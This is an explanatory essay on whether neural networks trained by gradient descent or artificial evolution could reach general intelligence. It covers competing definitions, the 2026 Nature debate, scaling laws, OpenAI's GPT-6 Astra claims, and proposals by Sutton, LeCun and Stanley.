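# Can a neural network evolve or develop toward general intelligence, and what evidence would show it

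## What the question means

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a machine that can perform or learn a very wide range of cognitive tasks, including unfamiliar ones, at about human level. The physicist Mark Gubrud introduced the term in 1997, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, and it caught on in the 2000s because it stood for competence across many fields. Most current attempts to build AGI use neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, rather than on hand-written rules. The weights usually start at random values, and an automatic procedure adjusts them repeatedly to improve the network's performance.

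A neural network can develop through training, which adjusts one network step by step, or through artificial evolution, which copies networks, changes the copies at random and keeps the best. Researchers disagree on whether either method could produce general intelligence and on what evidence would show it. Some of them disagree about the facts, but much of the disagreement arises because they are answering different questions.

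### One problem, solved twice

Suppose a network has a single weight, w, and predicts 2w, and the right answer is 6. If w starts at 1, the prediction is 2, which is too low by 4. A loss function turns such an error into one number for the procedure to reduce. Squared error, a common choice, gives (2 − 6)² = 16.

Gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates how the loss would change if the weight moved slightly. The slope of (2w − 6)² is 4(2w − 6), which is −16 at w = 1, so the loss falls as w rises. The method then multiplies the slope by a small number, called the learning rate, and subtracts the result from w. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 1 − 0.1 × (−16) = 2.6. The prediction is now 5.2 and the loss 0.64. A second step gives w = 2.92, and every further step removes four fifths of the remaining distance to 3, the correct value. A large language model is a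 network that learns to predict text and then usually gets further training to follow instructions and solve problems. It has billions of weights, but gradient descent works the same way, computing a slope for each weight and adjusting the weights to lower the loss.

Evolution can reach the same answer without computing any slope. Starting again from w = 1, we make four copies, each with a random change, or mutation, such as +0.5, −0.3, +0.9 and −1.1. The copies have weights 1.5, 0.7, 1.9 and −0.1, and losses of 9, 21.16, 4.84 and 38.44. Selection keeps 1.9, which has the lowest loss, and discards the rest. We then copy the survivor with changes of +0.7, −0.4, +1.6 and −0.2. The best of this generation has w = 2.6, the same weight gradient descent reached after one step. Evolution needed eight trials to get there, and would have needed more with less lucky mutations. But it needs only a score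 for each copy, so it works even where nobody can compute a slope.

Evolution strategies, a variant that researchers now apply to language models, waste less. As *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) sets the method out, it tries N random changes ε, turns each copy's reward into a normalised score r, and moves the parent's weights by α times the average of r × ε, where α is again a learning rate. Bad copies are useful too. In the example, the copy at −0.1 did worst, so its score is negative, and a negative score times a downward mutation pushes w up. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, tuned all the weights of billion-parameter language models this way, against a widespread belief that the method could not cope with networks of that size. (These were existing models, so the result concerns the improvement of a capable network and not the making of one from nothing.)

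Evolution and training by gradient descent are also more closely related than they look. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed a single network that receives small random mutations. Every mutation that lowers the loss is kept, and the more a mutation raises the loss, the less likely it is to be kept. They proved that, as the mutations become very small, the average path over many runs is the path of gradient descent. The proof covers only this simplest kind of evolution. Schemes with interacting populations, or with mutations that rewire the network, do not reduce to simple gradient descent, so the theorem gives no reason to think that evolution in general reaches the same result as training.

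"Develop" and "evolve" therefore mean different things in the question. A network develops when it changes within its own lifetime, as the single weight did when it went from 1 to 2.6 to 2.92. A lineage evolves when its members differ from one generation to the next, even if no member learns. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) compares this difference to the one between conditioning and natural selection: conditioning reinforces a single action, whereas evolution produces variants and then selects among whole patterns of life. The two processes can work together, as they do in animals, which learn with brains that evolved.

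### Three claims

People run three claims together when they say that a neural network can, or cannot, be generally intelligent:

- Existence: some setting of the weights would make a network generally intelligent.
- Reachability: training or evolution can find such a setting, with data, time and computing power that somebody could actually have.
- Arrival: somebody's network is already there.

Arrival implies reachability, and reachability implies existence, but the reverse does not hold. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California, San Diego, assert arrival. According to Erika Johnson's report for the university on their comment in *Nature*, they conclude that current large language models are already AGI by reasonable standards. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that current systems were "nowhere near"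 AGI (Fortune, 2026). Later that year he called AGI possible within five years, according to The Decoder. One can therefore deny arrival and still think it possible soon. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, hold that AGI is mathematically impossible.

People who argue that a generally intelligent neural network can exist often cite the universal approximation theorem. *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators* (Hornik, Stinchcombe and White, 1989) proves a version for networks with one hidden layer, a row of units between input and output. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant and passes the result through a "squashing" function, which rises from 0 to 1. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden units. The theorem guarantees that for any continuous function, any bounded range of inputs and any margin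 of error, however small, some network of this form with enough hidden units stays within that margin over the whole range.

This result is strong, but it shows only that a suitable network exists. The equivalent in the toy problem is that some w makes 2w equal to 6. Hornik and colleagues concluded that if a network fails in practice, the cause must be too few units, the lack of a fixed relation between input and answer, or "inadequate learning", which is a broad category. The lecture notes *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) point out that the theorem provides neither the number of units nor a way to find their weights.

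One example of this gap is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even or an odd number of 1s. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, can represent parity but fail to learn it in practice. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Flipping any one digit of any string changes its parity. The paper proves that a transformer with random starting weights almost surely computes a function that has many strings on which few or no single flips change the output. For long inputs, the settings that give parity fill a region of zero volume, and the paper concludes that training cannot learn it. The same networks reliably learned to decide whether 1s outnumber 0s.

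Training can stall before it reaches the right setting if it meets a plateau, a region where the loss is nearly flat. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) found plateaus in tree tensor networks, a simpler class of model that can also represent parity. Around a half-learned solution for parity, the loss becomes exponentially flat as the number of inputs grows. A gradient step is the slope times the learning rate, so the steps there are tiny. The paper also proved that, under a condition that keeps the weights small, these networks have no false valleys, which are low points from which every small step leads up although a better solution exists elsewhere.

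None of this shows that training cannot reach general intelligence. Furman and colleagues also stress that networks learn practical tasks well, so these tasks must have some structure that the worst cases lack, though theory has not yet identified it precisely. It remains open whether general intelligence resembles the practical tasks or contains something like parity. Whether training can find a solution may also depend on the training method. Kim and Suzuki (2024) proved in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* that gradient methods need a great many steps to learn the parity of a chosen subset of digits if they see only final answers. A single update is enough when the loss also covers the intermediate parities and the learner receives the correct earlier steps as it goes.

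Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) proved in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* that for some standard training problems, a near-best network exists but no algorithm, even a randomized one, can compute it with probability greater than one half. Their proof does not show that achieving intelligence is one of these problems.

Landgrebe and Smith object that the universal approximation theorem applies to a fixed function over a bounded range, while living things and their surroundings keep changing, so there may be no stable function to approximate. This objection is partly easy to answer, because a person who answers the same question differently after a day's study still follows a fixed rule if their whole past counts as input. But that input grows without limit, and the classical theorem covers a fixed number of inputs. So the theorem supports the existence of a generally intelligent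 network only if we assume that some bounded, fixed function would be intelligent enough.

### Three families of definition

Checking any of the three claims requires a definition of general intelligence, and existing definitions differ in what a tester would measure.

One family measures performance over all environments. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, took intelligence to be an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and made a formula of it:

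Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent: a rule that takes the whole history of observations, rewards and actions and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action.
- μ is an environment: a rule that responds to the history with a new observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments whose rules a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
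- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit. Reward in an environment with a 10-bit description is multiplied by 1/1,024, and reward in one with a 20-bit description by about a millionth. This is Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, in numerical form. Legg and Hutter illustrate the idea with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. A polynomial can fit these numbers and continue with 58, but the expected answer on an intelligence test is 10. They also discuss Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. It earned a very high reward in one rather complex environment and next to nothing elsewhere, so it scores below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions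 have led to reward.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to build a practical test from it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor behind the weighting. This matters because different weights could rank the same two agents differently. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that strong ability over all computable environments cannot be achieved with finite resources. That objection seems somewhat misdirected, because Υ is a scale, and a finite agent can score higher on it than another without mastering every environment.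 But the scale has no threshold for "general", which is a problem for the arrival claim. Legg and Hutter did not know where humans would score on it, and suspected that it might not be very high.

Other definitions rate a system by how efficiently it acquires skills. An adult can do far more than a young child, but the child may learn faster, and under these definitions may be just as intelligent. People who hold this view want a test in which the subject meets new problems, gets feedback and has to adapt, because a test of existing skill cannot separate talent from schooling. The best known of these definitions is François Chollet's, which rates skill gained against prior knowledge and experience. Goldfeder and colleagues would similarly judge a system by how fast it learns new tasks and how many it can learn, and they would drop the word "general".

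The remaining family of definitions compares machines with the human range of abilities. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in economic terms as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That wording has financial consequences. Scientific American reported that, under a revised agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, an expert panel must verify any declaration by OpenAI that it has reached AGI. The San Diego scholars also use a human standard, but they compare machines with individuals. They argue that no single person knows everything or masters every task, so a machine need not do so either.

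Using human ability as the standard for general intelligence has led to a dispute about whether people are general at all. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a co-author of the paper by Goldfeder and colleagues, says they are not, and gives the example that people are poor at chess compared with computers. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes Hassabis's reply that LeCun confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis argues that a brain has finite memory and time, but its architecture could in principle learn anything computable, and that people did invent chess. LeCun's camp answers that under real limits a brain can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Both points can be true, and the dispute is largely about what "general" means. It leaves open whether a network could match the range of human abilities.

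The choice between families of definitions affects whether a particular machine counts as generally intelligent. A network that had enormous stored knowledge but learned new things slowly might match an educated adult on a broad examination and still do badly on a test of skill acquisition.

### Turing's child machine

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed combining training with evolution long before anyone could try either on a large scale. He thought programming an adult mind by hand would be too slow, since he estimated that about sixty people working at his own rate would need fifty years. He suggested writing a program for a child's mind instead and then educating it. The first child machine would probably be a poor one, so the experimenter should teach it, see how well it learned, and then try another. In Turing's comparison with evolution, the structure of the child machine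 corresponds to hereditary material, changes to it correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment takes the place of natural selection.

Turing expected this to go faster than natural evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a mutation to fix it. Gradient descent has a similar advantage over blind mutation, although its direction comes from calculus rather than insight. Turing also wanted the machine to take instruction in a language, because the information a pupil can get from rewards and punishments alone is limited by how many are given. He recommended including a random element in the learning process because many different behaviours would probably satisfy the teacher, so a random search was likely to find one.

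Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his view. He had built one small child machine and taught it a few things, but he wrote that his teaching method was "too unorthodox for the experiment to be considered really successful".

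## The case that ordinary training is enough

Some researchers believe that ordinary training lacks nothing fundamental for general intelligence. They can point to language models that millions of people use, whereas Turing had only one small child machine. Some of them hold that these models are already generally intelligent. Others expect general intelligence once companies use current methods to train larger networks on more data and more reward.

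A network trained to predict text can learn more than how to write. It can predict the answer that follows "17 × 24 =", for example, by remembering 408 or by calculating it, and no network can remember every product. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues more generally that predicting text requires knowledge of the world as well as grammar. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that Agüera y Arcas suggested language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a machine that masters it gains a much broader capacity.

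Agüera y Arcas also distinguishes generality from skill. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general though barely articulate. He and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had made this case in 2023 in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. It compared the models of the time to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by later standards but could already run many kinds of program.

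### The argument in *Nature*

The San Diego scholars set out a fuller argument in *Nature* in February 2026. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, reason roughly as follows:

1. People have general intelligence. (The article assumes this and sets aside the view that nobody has it.)
2. A generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. It needs breadth, which means ability in several fields, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and it needs depth, which means strong performance within them. No exact threshold exists, but some cases are clear: people qualify and pocket calculators do not.
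3. Such a system need not be perfect, since even experts have gaps. It need not master every task. It need not resemble a human mind, since the brain is only one possible design. And it need not be superintelligent, that is, more capable than people.
4. People judge each other's intelligence from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head. They should judge machines the same way.
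5. Current language models do well enough to qualify by that standard.

Johnson describes levels of evidence for the last premise. The lowest is ordinary conversation. In a Turing test that other San Diego researchers reported in March 2025, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans. The next level is expert performance, such as winning gold medals at olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. Chen and colleagues hold that the best models have reached both levels. Above them is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people achieve either.

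The argument from this evidence is an inference to the best explanation, in which we accept that a system is intelligent because nothing else explains its behaviour as well. The philosopher Tim Maudlin describes the argument this way, and rejects it, in the discussion below Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* He imagines an enormous look-up table that lists a good reply to everything a tester might type. The table would pass any typed test, yet nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin concludes that the inference must also consider what we know about how a system came about and how it works. For example, a person's good answers are no longer evidence of intelligence if we learn that the person was secretly using a phone.

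The lookup table shows that good answers cannot be the definition of intelligence, but it does less to weaken the inference from good answers to intelligence. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 strings of 100 words, and even if only a minute fraction make sense, no physical device could store a reply to each of those. A language model must therefore produce its answers in a way that needs less storage, and intelligence is one candidate. Maudlin replies that size is irrelevant, because language models show that an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being enormous. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the question in dispute.

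### Four objections and the replies to them

Chen and colleagues answer a list of objections, and four of them seem to me­rit the most attention.

One objection is that language models have no model of the physical world and so cannot understand what they write about. Chen and colleagues reply that any system that can answer what-if questions about the world has a world model. A system that can describe what happens when someone tips over a full glass has, to that extent, a model of glasses. Ali Hasan objects at Daily Nous that this conflicts with John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person follows rules for handling Chinese symbols and gives correct answers without understanding a word. Testers can check whether a system answers what-if questions correctly, but anyone who sides with Searle will think that correct answers don't show understanding.

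Another objection is that the models lack agency. Chen and colleagues accept that present models do not form independent goals, but they argue that intelligence does not require it. They say the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers accurately but only when asked, would still be intelligent. Will Conner replies that general intelligence plausibly includes forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them adaptively. He has a point, because choosing goals looks like one of the cognitive tasks that humans do. However, the definition requires only "almost all" of those tasks, and the article gives no rule for which ones a system may lack.

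Critics also say intelligence needs a body. The article responds with the examples of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and an imagined alien who talks to us only by radio. It calls the demand for a body an anthropocentric bias. Daniel Story points out that the article's own definition of general intelligence is based on what humans can do. Conner thinks the real issue is feedback from an environment. If he is right, a body may not be necessary, since a program that operates a computer also acts and gets feedback.

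The remaining objection is that children learn concepts from a few examples, while language models need vast amounts of data. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level is as good a player as one who reached it in a year. This answers the objection if intelligence means what a system can do now, but under definitions based on skill acquisition, the faster learner is more intelligent. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, favors the second kind of definition. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be much more compact than a person and would have read far less.

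### Approximation or intelligence

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied to Chen and colleagues in a letter to *Nature*, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*. Marcus also published a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. The three argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence that holds up in new situations, and that scores on fixed tests are poor evidence of it. Developers increasingly train models on the tests themselves or on closely similar data. Some medical models, for example, answer test questions correctly even when key information is missing, but become unstable when the inputs change slightly.

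They also argue that very different processes can produce similar behaviour. In 1964 Herrnstein and Loveland reported that pigeons could learn to tell photographs with people in them from those without, and could then sort pictures they had never seen. This does not mean that pigeons reason abstractly. More recently, Loru and colleagues asked people and language models to rate the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models usually gave confident ratings, even when the uncertainty was explicitly flagged in the input.

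This experiment is good evidence that the models judged differently from people. It is weaker evidence against judging intelligence by behaviour, because the overconfidence is itself behaviour that the researchers found by testing the right cases. Chen and colleagues say that false memories and biases do not disqualify people, so errors should not disqualify machines. That is a fair point, but a person who knows roughly the limits of their knowledge is easier to rely on than a system that does not.

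Other parts of the letter's case are less convincing. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Yet they complain elsewhere that others have redefined AGI in economic terms, and a productivity forecast does not measure ability. They also describe AI solutions to open mathematical problems as recombinations of existing techniques, but they wrote this before AI systems proved several famous conjectures in autumn 2026.

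*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) objects more narrowly that better benchmark scores are not evidence that a system meets the structural requirements of general intelligence, because existing benchmarks do not cover them all. This seems too strong, since a benchmark that covers only some of the requirements still provides evidence about those.

### Could broad data merely look like generality?

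The models may instead succeed because they have seen so much text that nearly every question a tester can think of resembles something in it. In a discussion at Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), several commenters argue along these lines that language models only interpolate, or fill in between known examples, and cannot extrapolate beyond them. One adds that most of what people do, including in science, is interpolation too, so the limitation would rarely show.

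The claim is hard to test because the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation breaks down when examples vary in many respects. Given 1,000 random numbers, the chance that a new number from the same source falls between the smallest and the largest is 999/1,001, or 99.8%. If each example instead consists of 10,000 independent numbers, the chance that a new example falls within the known range on every one of them is 0.998 to the power of 10,000, or about two in a billion. Real text does not vary so freely, but the same problem arises. Another commenter at Leiter Reports, citing work by LeCun and colleagues, notes that when data has this many dimensions, virtually everything a network does with new input counts as extrapolation.

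A more useful version of the explanation predicts that models will do badly on subjects the training text barely covers, even ones that people find easy. This fits the legal philosopher Brian Leiter's claim that language models decide court cases more like law students than like judges, because they learn from written decisions and judges often have reasons that they do not write down. But a person who knew the courts only from books would probably make the same mistake, so the example shows a gap in the data, and we can't tell from it whether the learner is general.

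Some evidence suggests that ordinary training can produce more than imitation. In its best run, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved almost all of ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. Broad reading does not easily explain this result, although practice on similar games might. The view that models only imitate their training data also gets weaker as the data get broader. If a model's training covered everything people already know how to do, only tasks that are new to everyone could distinguish imitation from general intelligence.

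### What scaling predicts

The case for expecting more from ordinary training rests largely on scaling laws, which relate a network's error to its size and the amount of its training data. Kaplan and colleagues published an influential set for language models in 2020. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula:

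L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss, here the average error in predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The error for one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it.
- N is the number of weights.
- D is the number of tokens in the training text.
- E is the error that would remain however large N and D became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The fit gave 1.69.
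- A, B, α and β are constants. The fit gave 406.4, 410.7, 0.34 and 0.28.

For a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens of text, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. With ten times as many weights and ten times as much text, it gives 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086, or about 1.81. The amount of computation grows roughly with N × D, so a hundredfold increase halves the avoidable part of the error. The typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token rises from about 14% to 16%. (Besiroglu and colleagues re-analysed the data in 2024 and got different constants, but the same kind of curve.)

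These returns diminish steeply. *Position* (2026), which favours agentic systems over single large models, treats this as an inevitable bottleneck. But small reductions in average error can greatly raise the success rate on a particular task. Suppose a task has 50 steps, and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task in about 0.5% of attempts. At 99% per step, it completes the task in about 61% of attempts.

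The scaling law predicts a model's average error over all the text, but not how reliable the model will be at any given step of a task. So we cannot use it to predict which abilities will appear, when they will appear, or whether together they will amount to general intelligence. The law also covers only text prediction, whereas developers now also train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for results.

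Supporters of scaling often appeal to history. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that general methods that use growing computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where researchers tried to program in what they knew but large-scale search or learning eventually did better.

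This is a good reason to prefer learning to hand-written rules, but a weaker reason to think that current training is the right kind of learning. A model trained on human writing also depends on human knowledge, which it gets from the data instead of the program. Sutton wanted machines that could discover things as people do, rather than contain what people have already discovered.

### OpenAI's "AGI era"

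OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing".

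Brockman's main evidence was computer use. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he stressed Astra's ability to work through spreadsheets, forms and web pages, often faster than a person. This matters for generality because a system that can operate any program can attempt a great deal of office work. Brockman also said that AGI had come piece by piece, not in one big moment as he had once expected. He thought that in a few years people would date its creation to about now, and perhaps to this model.

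If the claim that GPT-6 Astra is an AGI is true, familiar training methods on a very large scale were enough to produce it. Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most of the calculation. 9to5Google's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, 'the world's most intelligent and aligned model'* quotes launch text in which the company credits years of work on pre-training (the text-prediction stage), reinforcement learning and alignment, which means getting a model to do what people intend.

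OpenAI's charter sets an economic standard for AGI, which is that a system must do better than people at most economically valuable work. Brockman's selection of impressive tasks, such as laying out a circuit board or drafting a tax return, cannot show that a system meets it. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, a major partner of OpenAI, nevertheless declared that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

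ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, did not endorse the claim either. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but states "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Ben Goertzel, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that Astra only did faster what he could do himself, and that it still lacked a creative spark.

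Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. A few such failures would refute the claim that Astra matches every human ability. Chen and colleagues never required mastery of every task, so the failures would refute their argument only if they were so many or so basic that "almost all" no longer applied.

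## The case that networks need a different kind of learning

Many researchers accept that a neural network could be generally intelligent but doubt that today's training will produce one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) separates two reasons for this doubt: more computing power and data may stop improving the models, or the improvements may never lead to general intelligence. Most researchers who want a different kind of learning worry more about the second, but they disagree about what is missing.

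### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Rich Sutton think networks need to learn from experience. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the human data that could still improve a strong model. Human data also can't include a theorem that nobody has thought of yet. An agent that learns from its own actions has a better supply of data, because as it improves it reaches situations that a weaker agent would never have met.

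Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in a form a computer can check. It started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians, then used reinforcement learning to generate 100 million more by trying out steps in a formal proving system. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Silver and Sutton also want rewards to depend on consequences. Developers often reward a language model when a person approves of its answer. An expert who only reads a cake recipe may reject a good but unusual one, and the model then learns to avoid such recipes. If somebody bakes the cake and eats it, the reward depends on the taste. For a broad goal like getting fitter, a network could combine several signals, such as heart rate, sleep and steps, and adjust the mix when the user is dissatisfied. The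 agent would keep learning for months or years instead of starting over with every conversation. It would plan with a world model, which predicts the results of its actions.

Silver and Sutton support this with history. A machine that learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one that learned from people 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People got beyond each stage by making and testing hypotheses, and a machine would have to do the same. This is a good argument about discovery but a weaker one about general intelligence. Silver and Sutton concede that imitation can reproduce many human abilities at a competent level, and say only that it probably cannot produce superhuman intelligence across many important fields. If general intelligence means human-level ability, ordinary training might still be enough.

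In a July 2026 speech reported in Jin's (2026) *The Static-Data Model Has Hit Its Ceiling*, Sutton defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals by adapting one's behaviour. He said language models have no goals and no reward, so they cannot judge whether an action was good or check whether a statement is true. On the Sequoia Capital podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he estimated that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and his former student Khurram Javed also called synthetic (artificially generated) training data "a big mistake". They hold that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's knowledge is always approximate and needs continual updating.

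Sutton proposes an architecture called OaK, for Options and Knowledge. An option is a skill with a stopping point, such as walking to the kitchen. The agent picks out features of its situation that matter, sets itself the problem of bringing each one about, and learns an option that does so. It also learns where each option leads, which lets it plan in large steps instead of single movements. According to *AI Must Evolve on Its Own, Like a Baby* (Hu, 2026), Sutton wants a model that can answer questions such as whether taking a certain job would make him happy. He admits that he cannot build OaK yet and that AGI may be five, ten or even twenty years away.

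Sutton remains unconvinced by the progress of language models. In Jin's *In Conversation with Sutton* (2026), also from July, he said he was somewhat disappointed that the industry had spent eight years concentrating on human data, though he welcomed agents as a turning point. That month he left the programmer John Carmack's company, Keen, to build an AI that learns in real time, as Constantin reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026). Silver is taking a similar approach. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) describes Silver's company as a $5 billion startup trying to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs.

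Supporters of ordinary training can reply that it already includes experience, because developers reward models when their code runs or they solve a math problem correctly. Sutton's complaint about missing rewards therefore applies more to the text-prediction stage than to the whole process. Silver and Sutton wrote in 2025 that the shift toward learning from experience might have begun, even for language models. In a footnote, they also count an agent as learning from experience if it adapts to feedback in its input without changing its weights. By that standard, a model that reads an error message and corrects its program is learning from experience.

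The remaining disagreement is mostly about how long the learning lasts and whether it carries over from one task to the next. Sutton's claim that current systems cannot discover knowledge looks weaker after the mathematical proofs AI produced in autumn 2026. But if reinforcement learning contributed much to those proofs, they also support what he and Silver recommended.

### Models of the physical world

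Yann LeCun told the news agency AFP in early 2025 that making language models bigger would not be enough to reach human-level AI, according to Fortune (2025). He thinks that a machine needs to learn how the physical world behaves, and that text is a poor source for this. Writers leave out what every reader knows, for example that a cup on a tray moves with the tray.

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A network that has to predict every pixel of a video wastes effort on details that nobody can foresee, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. JEPA predicts a summary instead. One network, the encoder E, turns a scene x into a short list of numbers. Another, the predictor P, takes that list and, if an agent is involved, its action a, and estimates the list for the later scene y. The error to reduce is:

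loss = ‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

Suppose the encoder keeps only the position and speed of a rolling ball. It summarises the scene as (3, 2), and the predictor predicts (5, 2) for one second later. If the encoder then gives (5.1, 2), the loss is 0.1², or 0.01, no matter how the leaves have moved. An encoder that gives the same numbers for every scene would make prediction perfect but useless, so training needs a further constraint that keeps the summaries informative. Once the model works, an agent can run several possible actions through it and choose the one whose predicted result is closest to its goal.

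However, a chapter on robots and other embodied systems in a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) argues that a system that only observes text or video cannot learn how to act. It typically learns which things go together, whereas a system that acts can test what causes what. This supports LeCun's doubts about text but also means that a JEPA needs data about actions as well as video. The chapter adds that a body is sufficient for learning about causes but not strictly necessary.

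Sutton, another critic, told his July audience that the industry takes too narrow a view of world models when it builds low-level physics simulators. This criticism applies more to programs that generate realistic video than to LeCun's design, which also aims to predict at a more abstract level. Sutton counts LeCun's company among those working on learning from experience.

The best reply to LeCun is Agüera y Arcas's argument that language models already learn about the world by predicting text. Human brains seem to separate language from reasoning. Musser notes that people who lose language through brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean separation. Many current models also learn from images.

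This reply is convincing for physical questions that people can ask in words. It is less convincing for knowledge that people use but rarely describe, such as how hard to grip a wet glass. The mathematical proofs and game scores of autumn 2026 provide little evidence about that kind of knowledge, so LeCun could accept them all and keep his objection.

### Search without a fixed goal

Kenneth Stanley, Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune, who worked on artificial evolution, worry that rewarding progress toward a fixed goal can mislead the search for it. Suppose a search for robots that can leave a maze scores each robot by its straight-line distance from the exit. If a wall stands in between and the way out begins in the opposite direction, the best-scoring robots end up pressed against the wall. The steps that lead to a major discovery, which these researchers call stepping stones, often look nothing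 like the discovery itself, so a search that rewards only visible progress discards them.

Lehman and Stanley's remedy was novelty search, which rewards a network for doing something new. Momennejad and Raileanu (2026), in *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, write the quantity to maximise as

Φ(θ) = dist(b(θ), archive)

where θ is the network's weights, b(θ) is its behaviour, and the archive holds the behaviours found so far. If earlier robots stopped 1, 2 and 3 metres from the start, and we measure the distance to the nearest of these, a robot that stops at 2.5 metres scores 0.5 and one that stops at 7 metres scores 4. The position of the exit makes no difference. Related methods, known as quality-diversity algorithms, keep the best performer of each kind.

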